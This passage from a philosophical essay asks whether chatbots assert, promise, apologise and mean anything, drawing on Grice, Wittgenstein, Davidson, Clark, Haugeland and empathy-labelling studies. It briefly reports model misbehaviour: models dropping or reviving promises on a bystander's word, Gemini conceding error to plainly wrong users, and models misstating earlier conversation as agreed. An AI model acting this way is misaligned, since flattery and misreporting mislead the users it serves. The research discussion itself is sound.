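Philosophers have described similar gaps for self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Löhr thinks the gap for speech differs because speakers have obligations to particular people. Anyone may condemn a drunk driver, but if you promise to mow a neighbour's lawn and don't, the neighbour is the one who can complain. Löhr considers two solutions. He prefers to broaden our notion of responsibility so that it covers some chatbots. The other is to say that chatbots perform no speech acts at all, but he thinks this would leave us with no language to describe what they do. Van Woudenberg and two colleagues choose the second solution, arguing that ChatGPT cannot assert anything because it cannot take responsibility for what it says.

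The second way is easier than Löhr suggests. We can say that the assistant displayed the wrong time or failed to switch on the oven without implying that anybody broke a commitment, just as we can say that a barometer was wrong. His argument about Amazon also depends on what the company promised. A manual that says the assistant will make mistakes for a year lowers what the buyer may expect, but a company cannot escape responsibility just by describing its product as a learner, and Air Canada did not escape it by describing its chatbot as a separate source of information. The gap is most plausible for remarks in which no company has a stake, such as an assistant's mistaken comment that the sun is shining. The loss is then usually small, and perhaps nobody owes anyone anything.

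### Promises

Promises are harder for machines than assertions, because a promise binds the speaker to do something later. According to Searle's account of when speech acts succeed, a promise is defective if the speaker cannot keep it. *Empty Commitments* (2026) applies this condition to language-model agents, whose deployment determines what they can do. A chatbot may write "I'll remind you at half past nine" although it cannot start a conversation and will keep no record of this one. The user will get no reminder, even if the chatbot would have helped when asked again.

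A defective promise can still be a promise. If a friend agrees to meet you at a station that closed last year, you can reasonably feel let down, and she can reasonably apologise. So a chatbot's inability to send a reminder doesn't show that it promised nothing. But the friend has some idea of what she can do and ought to have checked, and it is doubtful that a chatbot has obligations of this kind.

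A promise also gives its recipient the power to cancel it. If a friend has promised to wake you for an early train, you can release her from it, but another guest can't. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested whether models respect this in scripted workplace chats. Smaller models kept promises even after the recipient had cancelled them. Larger models, and those that reasoned before answering, dropped a promise when anyone told them to. Nearly all the models took up a cancelled promise again on a bystander's word. Telling the models who may release a promise corrected some of these errors. Giving them a record of each promise's current state, which an agent can keep for itself, corrected others.

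These errors matter for Löhr's point about what speakers owe to particular people. A system that drops its promise to you because a stranger says so has treated the promise as an instruction that the latest message can replace. An agent with the rule and the record would behave much more like someone who owes you something. Two uses of "commitment" in research on software agents help to describe what is still uncertain. The word first meant an agent's persistence in its own intentions, and later a social relation between agents. The record could support the first kind of commitment by keeping the agent to its task. The second kind would also require somebody you can complain to, such as the railway whose chatbot promised you a refund.

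### Apologies

A company can pay a refund on its chatbot's behalf, but it is harder to see how it could be sorry for the chatbot's mistake in the chatbot's place. In October 2024 a user told Microsoft's Copilot that an answer it gave a few days earlier had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, that it understood how frustrating this could be and that the user's trust was important to it. It then asked what the question had been about. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) use this and similar exchanges to argue that chatbots cannot offer genuine apologies.

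Magnus and colleagues contrast two extremes. A rote apology is one like the recorded "We apologise for the delay" that a bank plays to callers on hold. A categorical apology, a term from the philosopher Nick Smith, is the weightiest kind. Smith lists twelve features, which include accepting blame that is really one's own, naming the principle one has violated, committing not to repeat the offence, and feeling sorrow or guilt. Few human apologies have all twelve, so Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots lack abilities that even a modest apology needs, rather than relying on the list.

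One of these is first-person thought. To apologise, a speaker has to think of the wrong as something that *I* did. Magnus and colleagues say that a chatbot uses "I" because its training text is full of the word, and that repeating other people's first-person sentences doesn't produce first-person beliefs. This is a fair reason not to take a chatbot's "I" at face value, but it doesn't show that chatbots lack first-person thought. In Lindsey's experiments, some Claude models distinguished words they had been about to produce from words the experimenter had inserted into their responses, partly by consulting their own earlier states. This is far from guilt, but it is some ability to tell which words are one's own.

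They also argue that make-believe, which Mallory offers as an account of how we learn from chatbots, does not help with apologies. Someone who pretends that a chatbot has asserted something about trains can use the pretence to catch a train. Pretending that it has apologised mostly teaches us nothing except what is true of the chatbot within the pretence. They make an exception for a future chatbot that apologised more for worse mistakes and refused to apologise when it had been right, because its apologies would be informative. Piwek's trials with multiplication show that Google's Gemini fell far short of this in 2024, conceding error even to users who were plainly wrong.

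Magnus and colleagues argue mainly from moral relations. An apology repairs a relationship, and the person who accepts it treats the other as accountable and able to change. They say that chatbots cannot make plans or maintain long relationships, and that many forget a conversation when the user closes the window. They grant that better versions can draw on earlier conversations. A chatbot that gave someone the wrong train time, apologised, and from then on checked the live timetable for that user would do part of what a person who apologises commits to doing. They would reply that better performance afterwards doesn't show that the earlier words expressed a decision to change. They are right about a single improvement, but the reply would be harder to defend if apologising reliably led the chatbot to correct its behaviour and it made no correction when it had not apologised.

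Green and Michel raise the matter of feeling. A sincere apology requires regret, and regret feels like something, so any apology from a machine without experiences would be insincere. But an insincere apology is still an apology. A boy whose mother makes him say sorry to his sister has apologised, even if he is not sorry, and his sister can hold it against him if he pulls her hair again. So a chatbot's lack of feeling would not show that it cannot apologise. But it is difficult to hold a chatbot to an apology the way the sister can hold her brother to his.

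A company can apologise through a spokesperson, and "We apologise for the delay" on a station loudspeaker is a rote apology from the railway. When the railway's chatbot writes "I'm so sorry you missed your train because of my mistake", it seems to offer more. But on Smith's list, whoever apologises must have the standing to accept the blame and must acknowledge what happened. The railway has the standing, but perhaps nobody who works there will ever know that the chatbot gave the wrong time. The chatbot has the whole conversation in its input and can describe the mistake in detail, but it lacks the standing to accept the blame, so a traveller who wants the taxi fare back will have to write to the railway.

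## Does meaning something depend on the person addressed?

People often think of communication as a speaker putting a thought into words and a hearer recovering it. On this view, whether a chatbot means anything depends on what happens at the speaker's end. Some philosophers and linguists think instead that meaning arises between people. If they are right, we should also ask whether a chatbot can be a partner in a conversation, and whether the person it addresses could supply what it lacks.

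The weak form of the idea is that speakers and hearers reach understanding together. Your friend says something, you show how you took it, and she corrects you if necessary. Grice could accept that. The strong form is that nobody means anything without a partner who responds. This can't be true of every occasion, because your friend meant something by her remark about the train even if a door slammed and you missed it. But perhaps she could not mean anything now if nobody had ever responded to her. The best-known arguments for something like this come from Ludwig Wittgenstein and Donald Davidson.

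### Going on in the same way

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to write a series of numbers by adding two. The pupil does this correctly up to 1,000, but then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that he went on in the same way. The examples so far cannot settle who is right, because they also fit the rule "add two up to 1,000 and four after that." Further instructions may not settle it either, since the pupil could understand those oddly too. Wittgenstein concluded that following a rule is a practice, and that thinking one is following a rule is different from following it.

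The same goes for words. Your friend has used "ten o'clock" for many departures, but those past uses don't by themselves make it wrong for her to use the phrase tomorrow for a train that leaves at eleven. On a reading of Wittgenstein that Saul Kripke made famous in 1982, other people supply the standard by accepting some of her uses and correcting others. Some other readers think a person's own regular practice would be enough, so that a lifelong castaway could follow rules.

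If Kripke's reading is right, a partner contributes a standard that doesn't depend on how things seem to the speaker. People hold chatbots to such a standard when they correct them in conversation and score their replies in posttraining. Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, reports Reto Gubelmann's argument that meaning rests on a community's norms for using language, and that these norms leave traces in the training text which models can learn. Shanahan emphasises that a child, unlike a model, is born into a community of language users and learns from dealing with them and with the world they share.

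It is less clear that a chatbot can contribute a standard of its own. Users often accept its corrections to their arithmetic and spelling, but if it started calling eleven o'clock "ten", its developers would fix it and everyone else would keep saying "eleven". For now, a chatbot mostly passes on a standard that people have set. The argument is also about using words correctly, and someone can use "ten" correctly in a pronunciation exercise without telling anyone anything.

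### Two speakers and one train

Davidson asked what makes a word or a thought be about one thing rather than another. When a toddler says "Train!", the train causes her to say it, but so does the light that reaches her eyes. Her father sees the train too, and says "Yes, a train!" If we draw a line from each of them to the causes of what they say, the lines cross at the train, not at her eyes. Davidson called this triangulation. By responding both to the train and to her, the father helps to fix what her word is about. He also shows her that she can be wrong, by disagreeing when she calls a bus a train. Davidson thought that a creature that had never triangulated with another would have no thoughts at all.

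That is a very strong claim. A solitary creature can draw two lines to an object by looking at it and then touching it, and it can go wrong, as when ground that looked solid gives way. Davidson would reply that going wrong is different from having the idea of a mistake. He may be right, but showing that only another speaker can provide that idea takes more argument.

In a typed conversation, the triangle lacks its third corner, an object that both parties can respond to. The traveller can see the station, but the chatbot gets only text. Largely for this reason, Davidson argued in an essay on Alan Turing's test for machine thought that typed answers alone could not show what a machine's words were about, or whether they were about anything. The objection is weaker if the traveller sends a photograph of the departure board, because both can then respond to the same board. If the chatbot reads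 22:00 as 20:00, the traveller can tell it to look again, and the chatbot can do the same if the traveller reads the wrong line.

Davidson did not think a conversation partner could replace a speaker's intentions. Koťátko (2025), in *Struktura, intence a automatismy řeči*, describes Davidson's view as radically intentionalist. Koťátko imagines a Czech and a German who share a cell in São Paulo and have to agree on a plan, though neither knows the other's language or more than a few words of Portuguese. They piece sentences together from all three languages and fill the gaps with gestures. They have almost no shared practice to rely on, so each has to choose words by considering how the other will understand them. Koťátko believes that everyday talk is often much more automatic than this. He writes that we may call a language model a stochastic parrot, but should remember the term because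 we might need it to describe ourselves.

### Understanding each other well enough

The psychologist Herbert Clark studied how people in ordinary conversation make sure they have understood each other. According to the theory he developed with Edward Schaefer, as *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) summarises it, a contribution enters common ground only when the partners have given each other enough evidence that they understand and accept it. How much evidence is enough depends on what they are doing. Under the criterion from Clark's work with Susan Brennan, given in *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026), both must believe they have understood "sufficiently for current purposes". For example, "about ten" is precise enough for meeting a friend at a café but not for catching a train.

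Suppose that at 12.10 on Saturday morning, a traveller asks a chatbot when the last train leaves tonight. It replies that the last train leaves at ten. The traveller writes that he must have missed it by two hours. The chatbot answers that it meant ten on Saturday evening, and that Friday's service is still running, with a final train at 12.40. He writes that he'll run for the 12.40.

On Clark's account, the chatbot's first reply only offered something for the traveller to accept. His answer showed that he had the wrong night in mind, though he wasn't asking for clarification because he didn't know there was anything to clarify. The chatbot then repaired the misunderstanding. The traveller named the 12.40, which was better evidence that he had understood than just thanking the chatbot would have been. If he had thanked it after the first reply, he might have paid for a taxi even though they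 appeared to agree.

So a partner gives evidence of how they have understood the words, and the chatbot in this exchange used that evidence well. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) looks for the same moves in messages between partners working on a puzzle. One asks "which red piece?", the other describes its stripes, and the first reports that the piece is in place and asks what comes next. Text chat makes some of this harder. People prefer to correct themselves, and to do it early, so your friend might have said "ten, tomorrow I mean" in a single breath. *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (2025) points out that chat interfaces make the parties take turns, and often leave only repair that the other party prompts.

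A careful clerk would have asked which night the traveller meant, but chatbots seem less likely to ask. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a finding by Shaikh and colleagues that language models do far less than people to establish common ground, and tend to proceed as if it already existed. Models can also damage existing common ground. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* describes models that give inaccurate accounts of earlier parts of a conversation as if both sides had already agreed to them. If the chatbot later wrote "As you said, you want Saturday's train", the traveller might not notice the error. A product that keeps notes between conversations might also store the first answer without the correction. Gvoždiak argues that users end up constructing the context both for the model and for themselves.

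These are failures of degree, and better models may make fewer of them. A more basic difficulty is that Clark and Brennan's criterion requires both partners to believe that they have understood. If chatbots have no beliefs, the traveller and the chatbot can coordinate but never have common ground in the full sense. We could drop the requirement and count the coordination as enough, but then we would learn only that the conversation worked, not whether the chatbot meant anything.

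### Learning something from a partner

The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer was more interested in what people in a conversation come to understand through each other's words than in whether they understand the words themselves. In *Truth and Method* (1960), he argued that understanding is a kind of dialogue about a subject. We come to a text or a person with assumptions, which we notice only when something challenges them. If the dialogue goes well, we come to see the subject in a way that neither side did at first. For Gadamer, the meaning of a text therefore goes beyond what its author had in mind.

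For Gadamer, a partner in dialogue contributes a view of the subject that might be right when yours is wrong. A chatbot does this if it tells the traveller that the 12.40 doesn't stop at his station and he is ready to hear it, but not if it agrees with whatever time he suggests. Gadamer also gave this role to books, though, and a book can change a reader's mind centuries after its author has died. If a chatbot is a partner only in the sense that a book is, its users can have a real dialogue with its words even if no one meant them. In a conversation between two people, Gadamer expected both to put their views at risk, and a chatbot that gives up its view at the first objection probably had none to risk.

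### Who decides what was meant?

The chatbot may not have had a particular night in mind when it wrote that the last train left at ten. A friend who sent the same message probably would have, and her "I meant Saturday" would report which night it was. If the traveller regenerated the chatbot's second reply, it might instead confirm that he had missed the train, much as a chatbot playing twenty questions may name a different object each time its answer is regenerated. In that case, "I meant Saturday" settled how the two of them would take the words from then on, rather than reporting what the chatbot had meant.

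Some linguists think people do this to one another all the time. Elder and Haugh (2018) object that most theories of speaker meaning deal with single utterances that speaker and hearer understand the same way, and so leave out misunderstandings. Elder, in *Negotiating What Is Said in the Face of Miscommunication*, proposes that what someone has said is the meaning that speaker and hearer jointly accept, even when it differs from what the speaker intended. Suppose a friend mentions the last train only to explain why she must go. You think she is asking for a lift and offer one, and she says "Lovely, thanks." On Elder's proposal, your interpretation can override what she meant, because she accepted it and it serves her larger purpose of getting home.

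Elder also points out that speakers often have nothing exact in mind. In one recorded conversation about whether a couple can afford a mortgage, one person says "if he has good rates, good bank rates, and he's got a steady job…" and trails off. The other answers "That's true." Several endings would fit, and the speaker need not have chosen one. So the chatbot's failure to settle on a night doesn't by itself make it different from human speakers.

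Bianchi, in *Writing Letters in the Age of Grice*, defends the speaker's side of this dispute, using cases adapted from Jennifer Saul. In one, Felix, who is good at both philosophy and typing, applies for a philosophy job. His professor thinks the job is for a typist, and writes only that he types well and comes regularly to tutorials. Her letter leaves out his ability in philosophy, which the committee most needs to know about, so they reasonably conclude that she is hinting he is no good at it. On a view that Bianchi associates with Marina Sbisà, among others, an implicature is whatever the text entitles readers to infer and the writer ought to accept, even if she never intended it. Bianchi answers that the professor did not implicate that Felix was a poor philosopher, because for Grice, to implicate something is to mean it without saying it, and she did not mean that.

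Intending to convey something isn't enough either. In Bianchi's view, a speaker must also make the intention available, so that the audience could normally work it out. In another letter, the professor praises Wesley's punctuality, his attractive choice of fonts and his "encyclopaedic knowledge of illegal pharmaceuticals". The committee reads too fast, remembers only that his knowledge is encyclopaedic, and hires him. According to Bianchi, the professor still implicated that Wesley was no good at philosophy, though she failed to communicate it.

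Bianchi seems right about Felix. When the professor learns what happened, she can truthfully say that she didn't mean that, but she should still write to the committee again. What she meant is separate from what she now has to put right, and the same distinction helps with the lift. Your friend can say "I wasn't asking, but yes please" without contradicting anything the two of you have agreed. People negotiate how the conversation will go on, which can differ from what one of them meant earlier. Even under Elder's own proposal, your interpretation counts only if it fits the speaker's larger purpose. A hearer can't supply that purpose for a chatbot that has none.

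Mazzone (2025) takes a middle position in *Communicative intentions*. He addresses an objection, going back to Wittgenstein, that hearers cannot access a speaker's private mental states, so those states cannot explain how hearers understand anything. Some theorists have responded by giving the hearer's interpretation priority. Mazzone instead treats the relevant mental states as representations of public connections between public facts, which both parties can learn. Neither party then has special authority over what was meant, so your friend can't decide afterwards that "ten" meant eleven, and you can't insist that it was an insult.

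In an earlier chapter, *Intentions in Spoken Communication*, Mazzone defends individual intentions against those who would replace them with something collective. He grants that much of what we say is automatic. A question usually prompts an answer without deliberation, and a social routine can serve a purpose that its participants don't represent, which he calls "a sort of proxy-intention". But he holds that an action is intentional only if knowledge of its likely result helps to guide it until that result occurs.

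This is a helpful test for the exchange at midnight. Answering a traveller's question is a routine meant to inform, but a chatbot can follow the routine without having that purpose. A chatbot with that purpose would keep checking whether the traveller had understood. The chatbot corrected him when he wrote that he had missed the train, but it might have learned to produce a correction whenever a user sounds disappointed. If he had written cheerfully that he would take a taxi and enjoy the ride, and the chatbot had still told him about the 12.40, that would be better evidence that the aim of informing him guided its replies.

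### Taking part without settling the question of minds

Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, thinks we should not wait for such evidence before saying that chatbots take part in language. Rival theories agree that people use language to coordinate what they do and believe, but disagree about what else a speaker needs. Leighton proposes starting with three abilities that coordination requires: responding suitably to what others say, repairing breakdowns, and correcting errors. In one example, a user asks what Paris is known for, hears about the Eiffel Tower, and explains that the question was about Paris, Texas. The model apologises and describes the Texan city's own Eiffel Tower, which has a cowboy hat on top. On Leighton's account, the model has taken part in linguistic practice, whether or not it has a mind.

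He adds conditions to prevent us from reading meaning into just anything. We are entitled to treat a sentence as about the world only within a practice where people can challenge it, where they withdraw it if it turns out to be wrong, and where observation counts as a reason to withdraw it. If someone asserts that a train arrives at three and no train has come by a quarter past, we should stop relying on the assertion. These conditions apply to the whole practice, so a chatbot's sentence can meet them partly because its users check timetables and look at platforms.

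Leighton also distinguishes norm-sensitive systems from norm-responsible agents. A norm-sensitive system adjusts when someone corrects it. A norm-responsible agent also recognises a claim as its own and sees that it has to defend the claim or take it back. In his view, language models are norm-sensitive but have no norm-responsibility. In a new conversation, a model may repeat a mistake it has just apologised for. He argues that memory wouldn't solve this, because retrieving an earlier statement isn't the same as taking responsibility for it.

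The first part of Leighton's proposal does what he wants, because someone who designs a ticket office can describe which misunderstandings a chatbot repairs without having a theory of intention. The second part is less neutral, because denying that a model can recognise a claim as its own already involves taking a position on its mind. Leighton treats it as widely agreed that language models lack mental states, but Cappelen and Dever hold that they are full cognitive agents. He deliberately leaves open whether the chatbot means what it writes, and asks instead in what sense, and for which purposes, it takes part.

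### How cheap uptake is

Perhaps the hearer determines what a chatbot means. On this view, the chatbot means that the train leaves at ten because the traveller takes it to mean that. Philosophers call a hearer's recognition of what a speaker is doing "uptake". The view is attractive because chatbots receive so much uptake.

But so did ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychotherapist, which often only rephrased the user's words. If someone typed "I am very unhappy these days", it could ask how long they had been very unhappy these days. If it found nothing it could use, it might ask them to go on. Weizenbaum explained in 1966 why he had chosen a therapist. If you tell a psychiatrist that you went for a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", you will assume the request has some purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users made the same assumption,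 but its requests had no purpose.

If uptake were enough for speaker meaning, ELIZA would have meant many things, and so would a creaking door that a frightened listener heard as a warning. One could require instead that the uptake be reasonable and that the machine respond well when a user challenges it. ELIZA would fail because it couldn't explain what it meant by a question about boats, while current chatbots would often pass. But the chatbot would then differ from ELIZA in what it can do, and the hearer's uptake would play no part in the distinction.

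Users may not interpret a chatbot's words as they would a person's. Researchers at the University of Oslo are investigating whether we work out what a chatbot intends, as Griceans think we do with people, or understand its words in some other way.

### The same message with a different label

Several experiments have tested how much hearers' beliefs about the source matter. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a difficult situation they had been through. Each then received a reply from a person or from Microsoft's Bing Chat, and the researchers separately varied what they told people about its source. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. The two effects roughly cancelled out. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate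 than expert humans*, people felt equally heard by the AI and by humans when replies were labelled accurately.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 participants, in which an AI wrote all the replies and only the label, human or AI, changed. In the first study, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited sixty seconds for a reply that they were led to believe came from either an AI or another participant. Those who believed a person had written the reply rated it as more empathic, by a modest 0.34 standard deviations. If we picked one participant at random from each group, the one who believed a person had written the reply would have given the higher rating about 60 per cent of the time. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*,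 repeated the study with a different model and 272 participants, and found a difference of 0.47 standard deviations.

Part of this may be a general distrust of AI. In experiments with 4,976 people, Altay and Gilardi (2024, *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*) found that labelling headlines as AI-generated made them seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. But distrust doesn't explain everything Rubin and colleagues found. In their study, the label mattered most for replies that emphasised care and sharing the participant's feelings. Participants who suspected that an AI had helped the supposed human author also found the reply less empathic. Grice's contrast between the photograph and the drawing can explain this. "The last train leaves at ten" is useful to a traveller even if nobody meant it, as a photograph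 would be, but "I'm so sorry about your father" is worth much less to someone who thinks nobody meant it.

If that is the explanation, the label should matter more to the person addressed than to an onlooker, and there is some evidence that it does. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, had 641 people rate relationship advice written for somebody else. GPT-4's advice averaged 4.13 out of 5 for quality when labelled as human and 3.91 when labelled as AI, but the overall effect of the label was not statistically significant. However, the experiment differed from the others in its texts as well as its audience, because the researchers had picked texts that earlier readers thought sounded especially human.

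*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports that people found medical advice less empathic, by 0.27 standard deviations, and less reliable, by 0.28, when it was labelled as coming from an AI than when it was labelled as human. The label made no difference to how comprehensible they found the advice, as we would expect if sentence meaning doesn't depend on the speaker.

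These ratings don't show whether the AI meant anything. In the studies by Rubin and colleagues, an AI produced the replies in the same way for both groups. If uptake created speaker meaning, the AI would have meant its sympathy only when addressing the participants whom the researchers had misled about who was writing. The other group's low ratings aren't evidence that it meant nothing, either, because those participants had only the words and the label to judge by, and both would have been the same whatever was happening inside the model.

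## Must a speaker be conscious or care about anything?

Someone whose father has died will usually want "I'm so sorry" to come from a person, who can feel sorrow and care about them. Some philosophers think that a speaker needs one of these capacities even to tell you when the last train leaves. A system might have either capacity without the other. We can imagine a creature that sees colours but doesn't mind what happens to it. If caring consists in setting priorities and sticking to them, a machine might care about something without experiencing anything.

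### Aboutness from experience

For several decades, philosophers widely assumed that consciousness and aboutness were independent (Mendelovici and Bourget 2022, *Consciousness and Intentionality*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) describes the opposing view, that aboutness comes from experience. In its usual version, every state that is about something either is a conscious experience or gets its aboutness at least partly from conscious experiences. A chatbot's words could still be about trains, because conscious people have long used those words for trains. But on most versions, a chatbot without experiences would have no thought about trains for the words to express.

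Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued for the view in 2002, starting from perception. When you see a red pen on a table, you see the red as belonging to an object in a particular place. They concluded that such an experience is about something simply by being the experience it is, and they thought the same of conscious thoughts. For example, "Visiting relatives can be boring" may be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. The words sound the same in your head either way, but they held that the two thoughts feel different.

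If they are right, experience can be enough for aboutness. To exclude an unfeeling machine, one also has to show that nothing else is enough, and Searle tried to do this in the 1990s. Someone can believe that Superman flies without believing that Clark Kent does, although they are the same man. Searle called the way in which a state represents its object its aspectual shape, and argued roughly as follows:

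1. Every state that is about something has an aspectual shape.
2. Only conscious states, and dispositions to have conscious states, have aspectual shapes.
3. So only those states are about anything.

Searle called the resulting link between aboutness and consciousness the connection principle. The second premise is doubtful, because a system could have one state that makes it look up at the sky when it hears "Superman" and another that sends it to a reporter's desk when it hears "Clark Kent". Defenders reply that such differences never settle exactly what a state is about. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts, so no behaviour could show that you are thinking of the rabbit rather than its parts, but defenders say the two thoughts feel different.

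It is hard to see how a feeling could fix exactly what someone means. Wittgenstein's pupil might have felt strongly that he understood "add two", but that feeling would not have determined what he should write after 1,000. The philosopher Robert Wilson tried twice to think that George Bush was President. The first thought came with sights and sounds from a speech, the second with nothing Bush-like. Those who think experience fixes content can allow different experiences to fix the same content, but Wilson's second thought seems to have come with very little experience that could fix it. If explaining what fixes exact content is a problem for machines, it may be a problem for people too.

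### Beliefs nobody is thinking about

While your friend was thinking only about the soup, she still believed that the last train left at ten. Searle holds that her belief was about the train because she was disposed to think of it consciously. The philosopher Angela Mendelovici denies that such a belief is strictly about anything until it becomes a conscious thought. Uriah Kriegel argues that it is about the train because an ideal interpreter, perfectly rational and knowing all the relevant facts, would say that it is.

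Searle's answer has trouble with a manager who sincerely thinks that women are as able as men but always promotes the man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we would naturally say this manager has sexist beliefs, although they contradict the manager's conscious thoughts. Mendelovici's answer, which gives content only to conscious states, avoids this difficulty but has trouble with unconscious intentions. If your friend decided at seven to catch the ten o'clock train, her intention may have made her refuse a second glass of wine at nine without crossing her mind. It would be strange if the intention wasn't about the train at that moment. Few people notice their own communicative intentions either, so on this account most of us would mean very little by what we say.

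Kriegel's answer is the most favorable to machines. On his view, the aboutness comes from the experiences of an ideal interpreter, who need only be possible. If such an interpreter would attribute to a chatbot the belief that the train leaves at ten, the chatbot has a derived state about the train, whether or not it feels anything. In practice, this view is close to interpretationism.

### The speaker who feels nothing

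Suppose your friend has never had an experience of any kind, but her behavior and brain processes are the same as in real life. She glances at the clock, tells you that the last train leaves at ten, and repeats it when a slamming door drowns her out. By Searle's principle, she means nothing, because she has no conscious states and no disposition to have any.

A theory based on function or history gives the opposite answer. On such a theory, it doesn't matter whether your friend feels anything, because her state carries information about the train, guides what she does and has the function of doing so. Woodward objects that causal relations alone cannot make a state about anything. A defender of functions can agree that causal relations aren't enough, since a function also determines when the state is wrong, but Woodward would presumably ask why adding that should be enough.

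If you learned the truth about your friend, you would stop saying that she had enjoyed the soup, but you would probably still say that she had told you about the train. This is some evidence that telling doesn't require experience, though a follower of Searle could say that we are then using "told" as loosely as when we say that a timetable told us something.

Defenders of the experience view can also dismiss her as imaginary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they need to claim only that all *actual* aboutness comes from experience. But chatbots are actual, so nobody can know that this claim is true without first knowing that no unfeeling chatbot has states about the world. The view therefore can't exclude chatbots unless an argument like Searle's shows that aboutness can come only from experience.

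If it does succeed, current chatbots probably don't mean anything by what they say. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that today's language models are unlikely to be conscious. Some researchers think that consciousness depends on the workings of living bodies. Others think a machine could be conscious, but that these models lack features that leading theories require, such as feedback loops and a "global workspace" that combines information from different parts of the system. Engineers might add such features later. The public is less sceptical. In one survey, 67 per cent of American adults attributed at least some consciousness to ChatGPT.

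### Giving a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland, who introduced the distinction between original and derived aboutness, wrote instead that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn".

Haugeland first developed the idea in an essay summarised in *The Prospects for AI*, a set of course notes from Lancaster University. One of the essay's examples is a woman whose pet rat, frightened by a dog, runs up the leg of her jeans. "Very sheepishly", she lets the jeans down to free it, and passers-by applaud. German has several words for "sheepish", some suggesting stupidity and others bashfulness. Haugeland thought that a translator would choose correctly only by appreciating her embarrassment, which requires a sense of oneself as something that events can awkwardly compromise.

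This claim has held up poorly as a prediction about translation, since current chatbots handle such stories without much trouble. *Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* makes two objections that help explain why: a system might understand people's concern for themselves without simulating it, and it might simulate that concern without having it. Haugeland's defenders can accept the second objection, because they doubt that simulated concern is enough for understanding. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, applies the idea to language models and treats caring as a condition for any understanding at all, rather than as one more ability.

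Haugeland gave a better argument in a 2006 interview with Costas Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*. A state can be about something only if it can be right or wrong about it, and the thing itself must determine which. Scientists meet this condition by holding theories that rule out some results and then looking for those results. When theory and observation conflict, they have to respond, and sometimes they must even be ready to give up the whole theory. Somebody who didn't care about such conflicts couldn't be a scientist. Haugeland concluded that original aboutness, at least of the human kind, requires people who take responsibility for getting things right.

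For a chatbot, the test would be a conflict between its sources. If the railway's timetable gives a departure time of ten o'clock and a traveller's photograph of the departure board shows eleven, a system that merely repeats the timetable has no stake in the truth. An agent that checks for delays and withdraws its first answer is doing part of what Haugeland asked for. He would have said that it was only following instructions, since a computer cannot refuse to run the program with the highest priority. But Haugeland dismissed the Chinese Room argument on the ground that nobody had ever expected the processor to understand Chinese, only the whole system. By the same reasoning, the whole system may be able to refuse a request even though its processor can't refuse an instruction.

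Still, a system that checks the board may have only a goal. Millière and Buckner cite Patrick Butlin's distinction between goals and desires, which come closer to caring. A system has goals if it can learn to choose outputs that help it reach some result over several steps. To have desires, it must also reason with its goals and have learned a coherent set of them. Most agents don't meet this standard because their designers specify their goals. Topos Institute's *Care at the Edge of Automation* (2025) adds that caring raises the question of what is worth doing.

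An agent might have the task of getting a traveller onto the last train. If she writes that she has a pain in her chest, an agent with only that goal will tell her to hurry, but somebody who cared about her would tell her to call an ambulance, even if she missed the train. A well-trained chatbot would probably tell her to call an ambulance too, so a machine can have priorities like those of a caring person. It is less clear what the machine has at stake. If its developers told it to sell her a first-class ticket instead, it might change tasks, whereas a friend can't stop caring on request and would be worse off if the traveller died.

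None of this shows that every speaker must care about the hearer. A ticket clerk who doesn't care about passengers can still tell you when the train leaves, and mean it. Haugeland could reply that the clerk cares about something, even if only about not looking foolish. Clerks do, but this doesn't explain why the clerk's fear of embarrassment should give the sentence its meaning.

### "I am sorry for your loss"

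Caring matters more when the words express concern. To use "I am sorry for your loss" correctly, a speaker needs to know that it is said to someone who has been bereaved. To be sincere, the speaker must also be sorry.

Sincere condolences don't require a pang of sorrow each time. An undertaker who offers them to four families in a day may feel nothing by the last. She is still sincere if their loss matters to her, and giving the fourth family as much time as the first suggests that it does. A colleague who only wants the dead man's office may feel as little as she does and say the same words just as gently, but he is insincere because he doesn't care about the loss.

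It is harder to say whether someone who had never felt anything could be sorry. Galen Strawson, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that anguish at a death includes consciously taking in that the person is dead. If so, sorrow includes the conscious thought and is not just a sensation that accompanies it. The friend without experiences could change her plans to come to the funeral, and would have something like the undertaker's concern, but she would lack part of what we ordinarily call sorrow. She could still mean that she was sorry, as the insincere colleague does.

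A chatbot may be neither sincere nor insincere. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, discusses the suggestion that language models are bullshitters in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, speakers who don't care whether what they say is true. Almotahari thinks this may be too charitable, because a bullshitter at least understands why truth matters in conversation. A chatbot's condolences might then be more like the printed verse in a sympathy card, which is neither until somebody sends it.

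### Respect that nobody has to return

Almotahari's main argument connects caring with assertion, using Stephen Darwall's account of respect. On that account, to respect something is to be disposed to give it proper weight in deciding what to do, and to act accordingly. A boxer respects an opponent's left hook in this sense. A speaker has *discursive* respect for a hearer if the speaker gives proper weight to what the hearer wants from the conversation.

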